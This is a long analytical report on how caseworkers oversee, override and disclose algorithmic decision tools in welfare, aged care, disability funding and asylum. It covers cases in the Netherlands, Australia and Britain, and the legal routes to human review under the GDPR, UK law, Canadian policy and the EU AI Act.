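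The researchers give an example in which the government database that Avola relies on is out of date. Because Avola seems only to apply the law, a caseworker may trust its result and refuse benefits to someone who qualifies. The result is wrong even if the legal rules are correct, because the facts are wrong. If quality staff read only the decisions that depart from Avola's recommendation, they will miss this case, while still reviewing the caseworker who spotted the old data and spent half an hour proving it.

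The city also knows little about how often Avola is wrong. According to its human rights assessment of the tool, errors happen, but so marginally "that no number can be attached to it", and nobody tracked error metrics. Without an error rate, a quality checker can't judge whether a caseworker departs from Avola too often or too rarely.

### Australian tools without an override

In Australia's aged-care system, an assessor who disagrees with the funding level an algorithm assigns cannot overrule it. On 1 November 2025 the government began Support at Home, a programme that pays for help such as nursing and cleaning so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor can enter the answers online, in an app, or on paper first, according to the Department of Health,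 Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6* (2026). The algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels.

The assessor cannot change that level, even when she judges it to be clinically wrong, as Liao explains in a guide for families. Assessors had reason to expect that they could, because official guidance from May 2025 explicitly let them accept or adjust the tool's results, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). Yet *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024. If both accounts are right, assessors were offered a power in the guidance that the government had decided a year earlier to remove.

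Sam Rae, the minister responsible for aged care, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). It does rely on assessors, because it has nothing to process until they fill in the form. But Rae's statement doesn't address the objection, which is about what happens when a correctly completed form produces the wrong funding level. At the Senate inquiry, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the result.

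There is a respectable case for removing the override. The department insists that the tool is a set of rules laid down in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence, and its stated aim is consistency across the country. If assessors could adjust the result, a woman with a persuasive daughter might get more help than an equally frail neighbour with no family. Fixed rules prevent that unfairness, but they don't remove discretion. Two assessors can still describe the same woman's mobility differently, and the algorithm will then produce different budgets.

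In 2026 the department introduced a function that lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment, but it still did not give them an override. Sector experts call the function a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

The function should help when the assessor made a mistake. If she forgot to record two falls, she can add them and the algorithm can calculate again. But if she recorded everything correctly and the rules give too little weight to falls, an honest assessor has nothing to amend. A less scrupulous assessor, or perhaps just a kinder one, may describe the woman as frailer than she is until the funding level looks right. The record would then show the assessor and the algorithm in agreement, hiding the faulty rule from anyone who read it. Some Polish clerks seem to have adjusted their entries in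 a similar way, choosing the interview answer that produced the better profile.

Public evidence does not show how often the tool makes mistakes. Critics say that some people ended up with less support than they already had. HelloCare (2026) reports 989 requests for review between the tool's launch and mid-June 2026. That total does not give an error rate without the number of assessments, and many frail people probably never ask for a review. The evidence was still enough to keep the issue in parliament, where Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, championed a bill that month to restore the override.

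Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for people with disabilities. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that a computer program would generate participants' funding and support plans from 2026, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The agency that runs the scheme says that trained staff, not automated systems, approve plans. Both statements could be true, since staff can approve a plan without being able to change it. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* cites reports that an official who thinks a budget looks wrong cannot correct it directly and must request a new assessment with different inputs. Internal documents reported in March 2026 described the planned July start as at critical risk.

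The Administrative Review Tribunal, an outside body that hears appeals against Australian government decisions, would have faced a similar restriction. According to CathNews's summary of the Guardian's investigation, a manager at the agency told hundreds of staff that under the new model the tribunal could no longer alter a person's plan or restore funding, and could only send the plan back for another assessment. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* objects that the original decision-maker would carry out that assessment.

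A man who convinces the tribunal that his budget is far too low can still get the same budget again if the fault lies in the rule the program applies. The tribunal returns the case, a new assessor records the same needs, and the program applies the same rule. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a university research centre, raised a related concern about a disability bill then before the Senate, warning of "hidden limitations on internal and external review".

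The agency confirmed that its modelling showed the new planning system would save money. This gives the agency a reason to resist correcting individual plans, because each increase reduces the savings, but it doesn't mean the plans are wrong.

### Who should have to give reasons

Asking staff to explain why they overrode a tool has clear advantages. An official who dislikes people of a certain nationality could otherwise reject every recommendation that favours them. If she has to give a reason that someone can check, she may decide not to, or a supervisor may notice a pattern in her rejections. The reasons also help whoever maintains the tool to find faults, for example when fifty officers all write that the passport data was out of date.

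However, a rule that requires reasons only for rejecting a recommendation doesn't address biased acceptance. An official prone to selective adherence can accept a harsh recommendation about someone from a group she distrusts without having to explain why. Since IPIC mostly proposes action against people, the officer who has to give reasons is usually the one who wants to spare someone.

Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for accepting as well as rejecting a recommendation would correct this, but it takes time. In the invented office with 40 cases a day, a two-minute note would increase the time per acceptance from 8 minutes to 10. Forty acceptances would then take 400 of the 420 minutes, so the caseworker couldn't reject even one recommendation and still meet her target. Unless the office lowered the target, she would be less able to disagree than before. To reject 15% of recommendations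 and write a note on the rest, she would need a target of about 31 cases a day.

The note also has to show that the caseworker checked the file. "I agree with the recommendation" takes five seconds to write and doesn't show that, and staff under pressure will soon be pasting in a stock sentence. It would be better for the caseworker to name the document she checked and the fact in it that supports the result, so that a quality checker could open the same document. This is worth two minutes when acceptance could lead to someone's detention or removal. For a tool that only sorts routine files into queues, checking a random sample of acceptances may be enough.

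An authority could instead require reasons for every decision that harms the person, whatever the tool recommended. Asylum refusals already need written reasons, so this would add little work there. But a caseworker can justify a refusal in the letter without mentioning the recommendation, and she may have found her reasons only after seeing it. So the file should also record what the tool recommended and what she checked before following it.

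### Training, skill and reporting faults

Caseworkers also need to understand a tool well enough to disagree with its recommendations for the right reasons. The Douglas County teams sometimes objected to a risk score because they misunderstood what went into it. Schwarzmann recommends specialised training for decision-makers and judges on the effects of such tools. Privacy International found the guidance to caseworkers on IPIC and the tagging tool unclear and inconsistent. Good training would include practice on files with planted errors, so that officers learn when to reject a recommendation as well as which buttons to press.

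Caseworkers who mostly confirm a tool's results can also lose skill, because they get less practice at recognizing a strong claim. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, complains that clinical assessors in Australia now enter information into a computer and no longer decide what funding a person needs. If parliament restores their power to override the result, some assessors may never have set a funding level themselves.

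Overriding a recommendation doesn't fix the tool. An officer can reject every recommendation they see from a faulty IPIC rule, but the rule may continue to pick people out. To prevent this, officers need to be able to report the rule as well as the case. In the redacted guide, the only visible reason for rejection is "reason not listed", so outsiders can't tell whether the full list includes a faulty rule. The Dutch city sends incident reports to Avola's supplier, but a civil society participant could not tell whether they described citizens' cases or were just technical logs. The city passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that if nobody combines them, a repeated error may look like a series of unrelated ones.

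Warnings from insiders don't always change a tool's design either. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant, was in a working group that helped design the Australian assessment tool. According to HelloCare (2026), Henderson called the version that went live a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. Assessors who agree with Henderson can hardly refuse to use the tool, because it is mandatory and an assessor who declined to fill in the form would leave the older person waiting for any funding level.

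## Finding out that a tool was used

Applicants, unlike caseworkers, may not know that a tool exists. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that in British asylum cases the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about its summary and search tools. The briefing is by Open Rights Group, the digital rights group that commissioned the legal opinion on those tools. An applicant's representative (a lawyer or adviser) therefore has to find out whether one was used, and it makes sense to start with the quickest routes.

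| Route | Who can use it | Usual time in Britain | What it can reveal | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision letter and privacy notice | The applicant | None | A general mention of automated tools | No mention of tools that only advise |
| Public register | Anyone | Minutes | A tool's name and purpose | No entry for the tool |
| Request for one's own data | The applicant or a representative | One month, or up to three if complex | Scores, flags and summaries about the applicant | Harm to immigration control |
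| Case file | An applicant who appeals or sues | Depends on the court's timetable | Documents behind the decision | The authority denies relying on the output |
| Freedom of information request | Anyone | 20 working days, or many months after a refusal | Manuals, risk assessments and statistics | Harm to immigration control, or plans to publish later |
| Parliamentary question | An MP or a member of the Lords | One to three weeks in recent examples | An official statement about the tool | An incomplete answer |

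### Letters and privacy notices

A refusal letter doesn't have to mention any software. The privacy notice, which describes what the authority does with personal data, may not reveal the tool either, because the specific duty to tell people about solely automated decisions doesn't cover tools that only advise.

A representative can still look for clues, such as a fact in the letter that did not come up in the interview, or identical odd phrasing in letters to different clients. These clues are weak evidence, because caseworkers pasted standard paragraphs into letters long before language models existed.

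In June 2025, a peer asked the government what it had concluded about telling people when a public body used automation for all or part of a decision. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Bodies* (2025), the minister mentioned official guidance and recent legislation but did not answer that part of the question.

### What the registers leave out

Britain's official register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in to describe their tools. Central government departments must use it, while *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other organisations to do so. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public.

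*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, counted 125 records published under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136, from 73 public bodies. One record describes the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). But Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) found that the Home Office's two asylum tools still had no published record in October 2026.

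The government nevertheless met its target of registering all relevant departmental tools by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded their associated public bodies. The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. An authority may also decide that a tool which "only summarises" has no significant influence on decisions. Authorities generally don't have to publish information in the register that they could withhold under freedom of information law, so the same argument can keep details of a tool out of both the register and the response to a request.

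The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, started its own register because of such gaps. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (Public Law Project, 2023) reports that the register opened in February 2023 with 41 tools, when the official one explained only six, and had 55 by that October. Its entries also show where equality and data protection assessments are missing. Shawn Mach, an administrator of the welfare advisers' forum rightsnet, noted that just under half of the tools had a public equality assessment. The charity rated five of the benefits ministry's seven tools as having low transparency. A representative who already suspects that a tool exists can use the register to find out what to ask for next.

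The Dutch register is much larger than Britain's. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. The two countries' totals are not fully comparable, because Dutch municipalities contribute many of the entries (Amsterdam alone has 69). Coverage is still patchy. Alkmaar has joined but published nothing, and Amstelveen hasn't joined. In December 2024, Open State Foundation complained in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that only 2% of algorithms were in the register after two years. Parliament was also unhappy with the pace, and the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a ministerial letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen.

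A representative can use a good register entry as a list of documents to request. The entry for Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, covers its data sources, the legal provisions it applies, the complaints procedure and the impact assessments the city carried out. But de Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which could not tell whom that city's register was supposed to inform. Other studies they review found that entries had too little detail to be useful or were too technical for citizens. Some critics therefore want registers written for watchdogs and other intermediaries, who could act on a citizen's behalf.

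In Canada, a federal directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates a tool's likely impact on a four-level scale, and publish the result. The directive covers tools that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so departments must also assess tools that only give advice. The immigration department has published assessments of tools that sort visa applications. However, departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and an applicant cannot learn from it how a tool sorted their own file.

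### Asking for the applicant's own records

British and EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the information an authority holds about them, usually for free. This is the best way to find out whether a tool affected a particular case. The representative should name the likely outputs, because a request for "everything" may produce hundreds of pages of notes that leave them out. For an asylum seeker in Britain, a good request would ask for any summary of the interview that a tool generated. It would also ask for any recommendation from IPIC, the tool that picks out people for immigration enforcement, along with the officer's response and the reason for any rejection.

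The Home Office can withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control, and it cannot supply an output that it has not kept. It could also argue that some answers from the country search tool aren't the applicant's personal data. For example, a caseworker might ask about the treatment of journalists in Eritrea without naming the applicant, and the answer could decide the claim.

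The case file may fill some of these gaps. In an asylum appeal, the Home Office has to provide the interview record and the unpublished documents it relied on. If the caseworker read a generated summary but cited only the transcript, the Home Office could say it relied on the transcript alone. So the representative should also ask whether the caseworker read a summary and, if so, whether they read it before the transcript or instead of it.

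### A year of requests about IPIC

Freedom of information requests are better for learning how a tool works in general. Anyone can make one without giving a reason. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring used responses to such requests to piece together how the Department for Work and Pensions, the benefits ministry, looks for fraud. They analysed 51 requests, according to mySociety's *How access to information can help us understand AI decision making*.

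Privacy International spent a year requesting information about IPIC, and complained to the regulator, before the Home Office disclosed how it worked. *Decision notice IC-304527-Q0F2* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the dates for one request about IPIC. The requester wrote to the Home Office on 18 October 2023. Within three weeks the Home Office answered several questions and released a redacted data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of using personal data. It refused to provide training materials or the information that caseworkers see. An internal review arrived late, in March 2024, and changed little.

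The requester complained to the ICO in May, and the ICO had to issue a formal notice to get a response from the Home Office. On 1 October 2024, almost a year after the request, the Home Office released redacted user guides and a fuller version of the assessment. The ICO allowed the remaining redactions in November. The Home Office said the sensitive material mainly concerned the "workgroups and filters" that narrow down the list of cases. Privacy International complained that the Home Office still would not say explicitly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about.

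Even with redactions, the guides showed the extra step for rejecting a recommendation. Privacy International attached them to its August 2025 complaint.

The wording of the request also mattered. The requester asked whether the Home Office used IPIC for several listed decisions, including removal directions and bail conditions, and the Home Office said no. When the requester objected, the Home Office replied that the list did not cover all immigration casework and that the department had to read requests literally. A better question would have been "For which types of decision or action does IPIC produce recommendations?"

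The Home Office's answer seems to contradict its training materials, which mention bail conditions and returns. The ICO saw no contradiction, accepting that IPIC only suggests which case an officer should take up next. That distinction is slight, since officers accept or reject each person for a particular type of action. A representative whose client's bail conditions were under review could easily have taken the Home Office's answer to mean that IPIC had not been used.

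The ICO was less sympathetic to a department that would not name its tools. In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions which AI tools it planned to put in the official register. The department refused because it intended to publish the records later. The ICO's *Decision notice IC-373952-J4Z8* (2025) ordered it in September to release the list within 30 days, except for a tool it had already published. The ICO gave particular weight to the requester wanting only names. Some of the tools were already in use, and the department had set no date for publication.

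Authorities tend to resist disclosing the details for longer. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the DWP went to court over details of the data risks in its model for checking requests for benefit advances. The model profiled about a million people in a year.

### Questions from Parliament

Members of Parliament can often get an answer faster, and an applicant can ask their local MP to submit a question. Home Office ministers answered one written question about the asylum tools in 19 days and another in seven. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces the first answer, given on 13 April 2026. The minister said that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots and intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation. A week later, according to Parallel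 Parliament, another minister said that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments.

Open Rights Group found in June that the Home Office had published neither kind of assessment for either tool. By October the department had released data protection assessments, but only in redacted form. The group's six-month investigation drew on six freedom of information responses, two ministerial letters and eleven written questions tabled by two MPs. The Home Office refused to disclose the summary tool's prompts, the standing instructions that shape what it writes. According to Open Rights Group, the official replies also conflicted over how much training caseworkers received, how mature the tools were, and how the department had tested them.

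Conflicting answers give a representative good reason to ask for the underlying documents, though they do not show which account is true. A minister's general statement about training does not prove that a particular caseworker was trained.

### Which facts would help someone cheat

The Home Office's main argument for keeping details of IPIC secret is that people could use them to "game" the tool. It told the ICO that migrants could make their cases look like an "extremely low priority" to avoid enforcement, and that they might identify unannounced operations. The ICO agreed that disclosure would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. It also had to consider that information released under freedom of information law is available to everyone, including organised criminals.

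The argument for secrecy is strong for exact rules. For instance, if IPIC did pick out people with a valid passport and no open application, someone who knew this could submit a hopeless application or throw the passport away. It is also reasonable to conceal planned operations, since advance warning would let people avoid them.

It is much weaker for the kinds of action that a tool recommends. Privacy International argues that this information doesn't explain how the tool reaches a recommendation. The requester in the ICO case added that migrants would need to know how the tool weighs different factors and be able to control those factors. Both points seem right, although the Home Office gave the ICO confidential examples that outsiders can't assess.

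A fact about a tool can help someone cheat only if it points to something that the person can change and that officials cannot easily check. A tool's name does not do this, but a risk factor sometimes does, such as the age gap in the sham marriage tool. A genuine couple cannot change their ages, but someone arranging sham marriages could pair people of similar ages. An applicant's own score, released after the decision, cannot help them cheat on that application, though an organised group could collect hundreds of scores and try to work out the rules.

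Telling asylum seekers that software summarises their interview transcripts would give them very little to exploit. Applicants who knew this might describe dates and threats more clearly, which would also help an honest caseworker. The Home Office published its own evaluation of both asylum tools in April 2025, so anyone determined to cheat can already find out about them. A sentence about the summary in each applicant's letter would let applicants know to ask for it.

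Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) says that officials also routinely cite "national security" to refuse requests about immigration technology or redact the answers. Details of access controls could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how knowing that an interview summary exists could.

Dutch practice suggests that enforcement bodies can be more open. Customs identified 48 algorithms for the Algorithm Register and published descriptions of them all, according to a letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen. The register also describes a rule-based tool that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers. A description can leave out the exact rules, so it can tell the public about a tool without showing anyone how to avoid it.

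### When the answer comes too late

An applicant in Britain normally has 14 days to appeal against an asylum refusal. A freedom of information response can take 20 working days, or about four weeks, and a request for personal data can take a month. Someone who makes both requests on the day of the refusal will probably have to appeal before either reply arrives. The usual limit for judicial review is three months, far less than the ICO cases took. A representative should request the applicant's data soon after the interview, before the claim is decided, and should not delay an appeal to wait for the reply.

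Early discovery also makes errors easier to fix. If a summary leaves out a threat, an applicant who sees the summary before the decision can point out the omission by email. After a refusal, they have to appeal to correct it. Once the appeal deadline has passed, they have to ask for extra time or persuade the Home Office to consider further submissions, and by then it may have deleted the summary. If the government has already removed the applicant, they may have to do this from the country they fled.

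Finding out late that a tool was used matters less in a merits appeal, because the applicant can tell the tribunal about the threat and win without learning about the summary. In judicial review, the tool's part in the decision may be the only ground for a challenge, so an applicant who doesn't know about the tool may see no reason to seek review.

Some errors become visible only when people compare cases. The Public Law Project notes that people often discover automated systems through strange patterns that individuals cannot document themselves. By the time anyone finds the pattern, many of those affected may have missed the deadline for a challenge. Applicants whom the Home Office had refused in 2015 were years past that deadline when it dropped its visa streaming tool in August 2020.

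## Claiming human review when the tool only advised

An applicant who learns that software flagged their file may ask for a person to review the case. The authority will probably reply that a person already has, since a caseworker signed the decision. In EU and British law, that reply is valid only if the caseworker had a real part in the decision. The caseworker's role matters much less in Canada, where the main rules apply whether a tool decides or advises.

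### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* that this right applies only when there is a decision, automation alone is behind it, and its effect is serious enough.

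The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the word covers more than a formal ruling. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government on software that selects tax returns for checking. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) treats any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision.

Palmiotto reports that when European regulators assess whether a decision was "solely" automated, they look for meaningful human involvement, and a token gesture does not count. The official must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. National courts and regulators have also examined staff training, reporting lines and chains of approval. The Dutch regulator expects the official to know how the tool works and how it shapes the final decision. The Douglas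 County caseworkers who wrongly believed that their risk score used criminal records might well have failed that test.

A refusal of asylum has a legal effect. Selecting someone for a closer look does not change their legal position, so it falls under Article 22 only if its practical effect is significant. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the extra time and effort of a light, routine check normally isn't enough, nor is a higher chance that officials will find a genuine error. But a higher chance of serious consequences can be enough, and so can effects that last, recur or spread to other settings.

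If a Dutch authority used something like Britain's sham marriage tool, a couple could point to the home visits and the delay to their wedding. They could also object if officials saw the red rating again years later. The regulator thinks that automatically storing or sharing a risk result for other uses, without a meaningful human check, will easily count as a significant effect and so needs a specific law.

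When all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision even if the person has not objected. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. An asylum authority has no contract with the applicant, and it is hard to call consent free when the applicant fears deportation. So the authority would need a law that authorises the decision and protects the applicant's rights and interests. Article 22 further limits decisions based on sensitive data, such as religion, political opinion and health, which asylum files are full of.

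Even where an exception applies, the applicant can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Expressing a view matters because a reviewer who hears nothing new from the applicant is likely to repeat the first result. A request for review doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal, so an applicant should not wait for the reply before appealing.

### Why advisory tools usually escape

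Palmiotto sorts tools into automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence, and explains why each tends to fall outside Article 22.

Automated triage assigns cases to officials, as in Britain's EU Settlement Scheme. The official who receives the case still decides it, so the decision is not solely automated. Automated suspicion flags people for investigation, but an official, at least formally, decides whether to investigate and later what to do with the findings. Automated evidence, such as a dialect report or a photo match, is one of several sources the official weighs.

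The categories also involve different harms. Being placed in the wrong queue may delay an applicant by months, a wrong suspicion may lead officers to enter their home, and wrong evidence may destroy their credibility. Article 22 treats all three alike because whether it applies depends on how much the human contributed.

The fully automated decisions that Palmiotto found in European migration were approvals, so Article 22 most clearly covers people who got what they asked for. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need visas, also issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing, and sends all other applications to an official. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 does cover favourable decisions because, unlike the parallel rule for law enforcement, it is not limited to "adverse" effects. But if the checks find something and an official then refuses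 the application, the applicant has a much harder case under Article 22.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

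An authority that says its tool only advises is making much the same defence that the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected in a December 2023 case about credit scoring. The Court treated the calculation of the score as the "decision", rather than the later refusal of the loan. No human took part in the calculation, so it was solely automated whatever the lender's staff did afterwards. It also had a significant effect, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

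The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender generally couldn't. The Court's later Dun & Bradstreet judgment deals with how much such an explanation must contain. Noguera notes that before the ruling, companies had assumed that having a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

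### Does SCHUFA reach a caseworker's screen?

In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision. A caseworker usually gets a recommendation from the authority's own system, so it is debatable whether the judgment applies.

A score that limits a jobseeker's options affects her in the same way whether it comes from her adviser's agency or another organisation. This is an argument for applying Article 22 GDPR in both cases. If the article covered only scores from other organisations, an authority could avoid it by running the tool itself. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) examined rulings from several sectors and concluded that intermediate outputs can be automated decisions when they materially shape the outcome, even if a reviewer rubber-stamps them without criteria for interpreting them or authority to depart from them. In a letter published by the Tweede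 Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government also read the SCHUFA judgment as covering preparatory steps as well as final decisions.

The Court's own reasoning counts against a broad reading. The judges described a risk of evasion when three parties are involved: the person, the scorer and the lender. If one authority both runs the tool and decides, there is no information gap, because that authority can explain both. The Court also did not have to decide how much reliance is too much, since the German court's question already assumed strong reliance. Palmiotto calls the case clear-cut for that reason and expects the test to be harder to apply elsewhere. A broad reading would also leave the word "solely" with little meaning. If any influential advice counted as a decision, Article 22 would apply even when an official had worked through the whole file.

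Austria's public employment service built a system that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low job prospects, using details such as age, gender, education and health. Being recorded as female lowered a jobseeker's score. The service wanted its advisers to concentrate on the middle group, where help seemed likely to make the most difference. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, but a lower court overturned the ban that December on the grounds that advisers made the final decision.

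According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco's *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (2025), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and applied it within this single agency two weeks later. The court held that neither the advisers' final say nor instructions to question the result by itself prevented the scoring from being an automated decision. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco call this interpretation very broad and note that the court gave little explanation for it.

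The court sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the employment service won again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the lower court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to override the system. However, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete the data and that the project was over.

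The two rulings are compatible. SCHUFA can apply inside one authority, but only if officials actually depend on the output. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch legal article, draws a similar test from the judgment, based on how a profile affects what its recipient does. This seems the better reading, because it prevents evasion and still recognises real review. But it requires applicants to prove how an office works when they cannot observe it. In an answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch government accepted that the standards for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

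An applicant who wants to test a claim of human review should ask how often people with an unfavourable output still succeed. The overall rate of agreement between officials and the tool can mislead. Suppose a tool marks 100 of 1,000 residence applications as doubtful, and officials refuse 95 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. They have agreed with the tool in 815 cases, or 81.5%, which looks like independent judgment. Yet they refused 95% of the marked applications, which is close to the pattern in SCHUFA. The authority can answer that the marked applications were weak. Having officials decide a sample of applications without seeing the marks would test that explanation.

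Polish job centres, whose clerks almost never changed a jobseeker's profile, would have had difficulty defending their tool under this test.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) confirmed that the right to learn the logic behind an output exists only if there was an automated decision under Article 22. An applicant who loses the argument that the decision was automated therefore also loses this right to an explanation. The court accepted that an output can meet the significant-effect requirement if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

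A generated summary fits the SCHUFA test poorly. A caseworker who reads nothing else depends on it completely, but it may not contain any conclusion about the applicant. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or reliability. A summary that lists "inconsistencies" is closer to profiling than a neutral summary of the interview, but the neutral summary could harm the applicant just as much by leaving out a threat they described.

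### Review without proving automation

EU law offers another argument for human review, independent of Article 22. Palmiotto discusses three rulings on software that screens data about travellers or phone users for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice required a human to re-examine each positive result individually before officials took any measure against the person flagged. The screening criteria had to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory. In the most recent ruling, on airline passengers, the Court added that states must give their authorities the staff and resources for these reviews.

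The Court based these requirements on fundamental rights such as privacy, without first deciding whether the screening was an automated decision. An asylum applicant whom a tool has flagged as a security risk could argue for the same treatment. The argument is weaker for a tool that sorts files by complexity, since the judgments dealt with mass surveillance and suspicion of serious crime. But an applicant whom an official has refused could make this argument without having to prove that the official had no real role in the decision, which is difficult.

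### Britain's replacement rules

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The decision must also be significant, meaning it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

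The default rule has changed more than the definition. EU law prohibits fully automated decisions, with exceptions. British law now generally permits them, with tighter limits in Article 22B for decisions that use sensitive data. An asylum claim almost always involves religion, ethnicity, politics or health, so a fully automated refusal would probably still need either explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. These limits don't apply if a caseworker was meaningfully involved.

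Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the authority must tell the person about the automated decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament. These regulations could add certainty, but they could also stop people from arguing that a doubtful kind of review isn't meaningful. The Home Office is part of the same government, so applicants have reason to watch how ministers use the power.

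Under the ICO's guidance on AI, which was written for the old Article 22, reviewers should actively assess recommendations rather than apply them routinely. They need the authority and competence to disagree, and they should weigh the recommendation against all available information and any additional factors. The ICO has been revising its guidance for the new law, so a representative should check which version was current on the date of the decision. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but the judgment does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

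Under these criteria, an accept button in IPIC would not prove meaningful involvement. An officer who read the case notes and knew they could reject the recommendation would probably meet the standard, but their record may be identical to that of an officer who failed it by clicking through a list. The applicant can argue that the Home Office has to produce the evidence, since data protection law requires authorities to be able to demonstrate compliance.

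The automatically calculated harm score in the GPS tagging tool may be easier to challenge. If no official can reconsider the total length of monitoring that the score sets, a person on bail could argue that no human is involved in that part of the decision. This argument treats the length as a separate decision, much as SCHUFA treated the credit score.

### Canada covers advice directly

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers administrative decisions and related assessments even when a tool only assists the official, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the decision.

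The duties increase with the four impact levels from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. At the two lower levels, a system may decide alone. At the two higher levels, the process must include points where people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. At every level above the lowest, departments must give notice in plain language that they use the system. They must also tell people how to challenge the decision.

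Canada's directive is a much better starting point than Article 22 for someone refused on a tool's advice, because it includes a human decision-maker among its safeguards, whereas in Europe involving one can mean the safeguards don't apply. But the directive is an internal policy for government departments, not a statute, and does not itself give an applicant a right to a second decision. An applicant can cite a breach in court, but would usually have to connect it to a recognised ground such as unfairness.

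### The EU AI Act's rules for asylum tools

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Point 7 of Annex III lists high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control, including lie detection, assessing the risk a person poses, and identifying people other than by checking travel documents. The list also includes tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, so the Act covers tools that advise officials.

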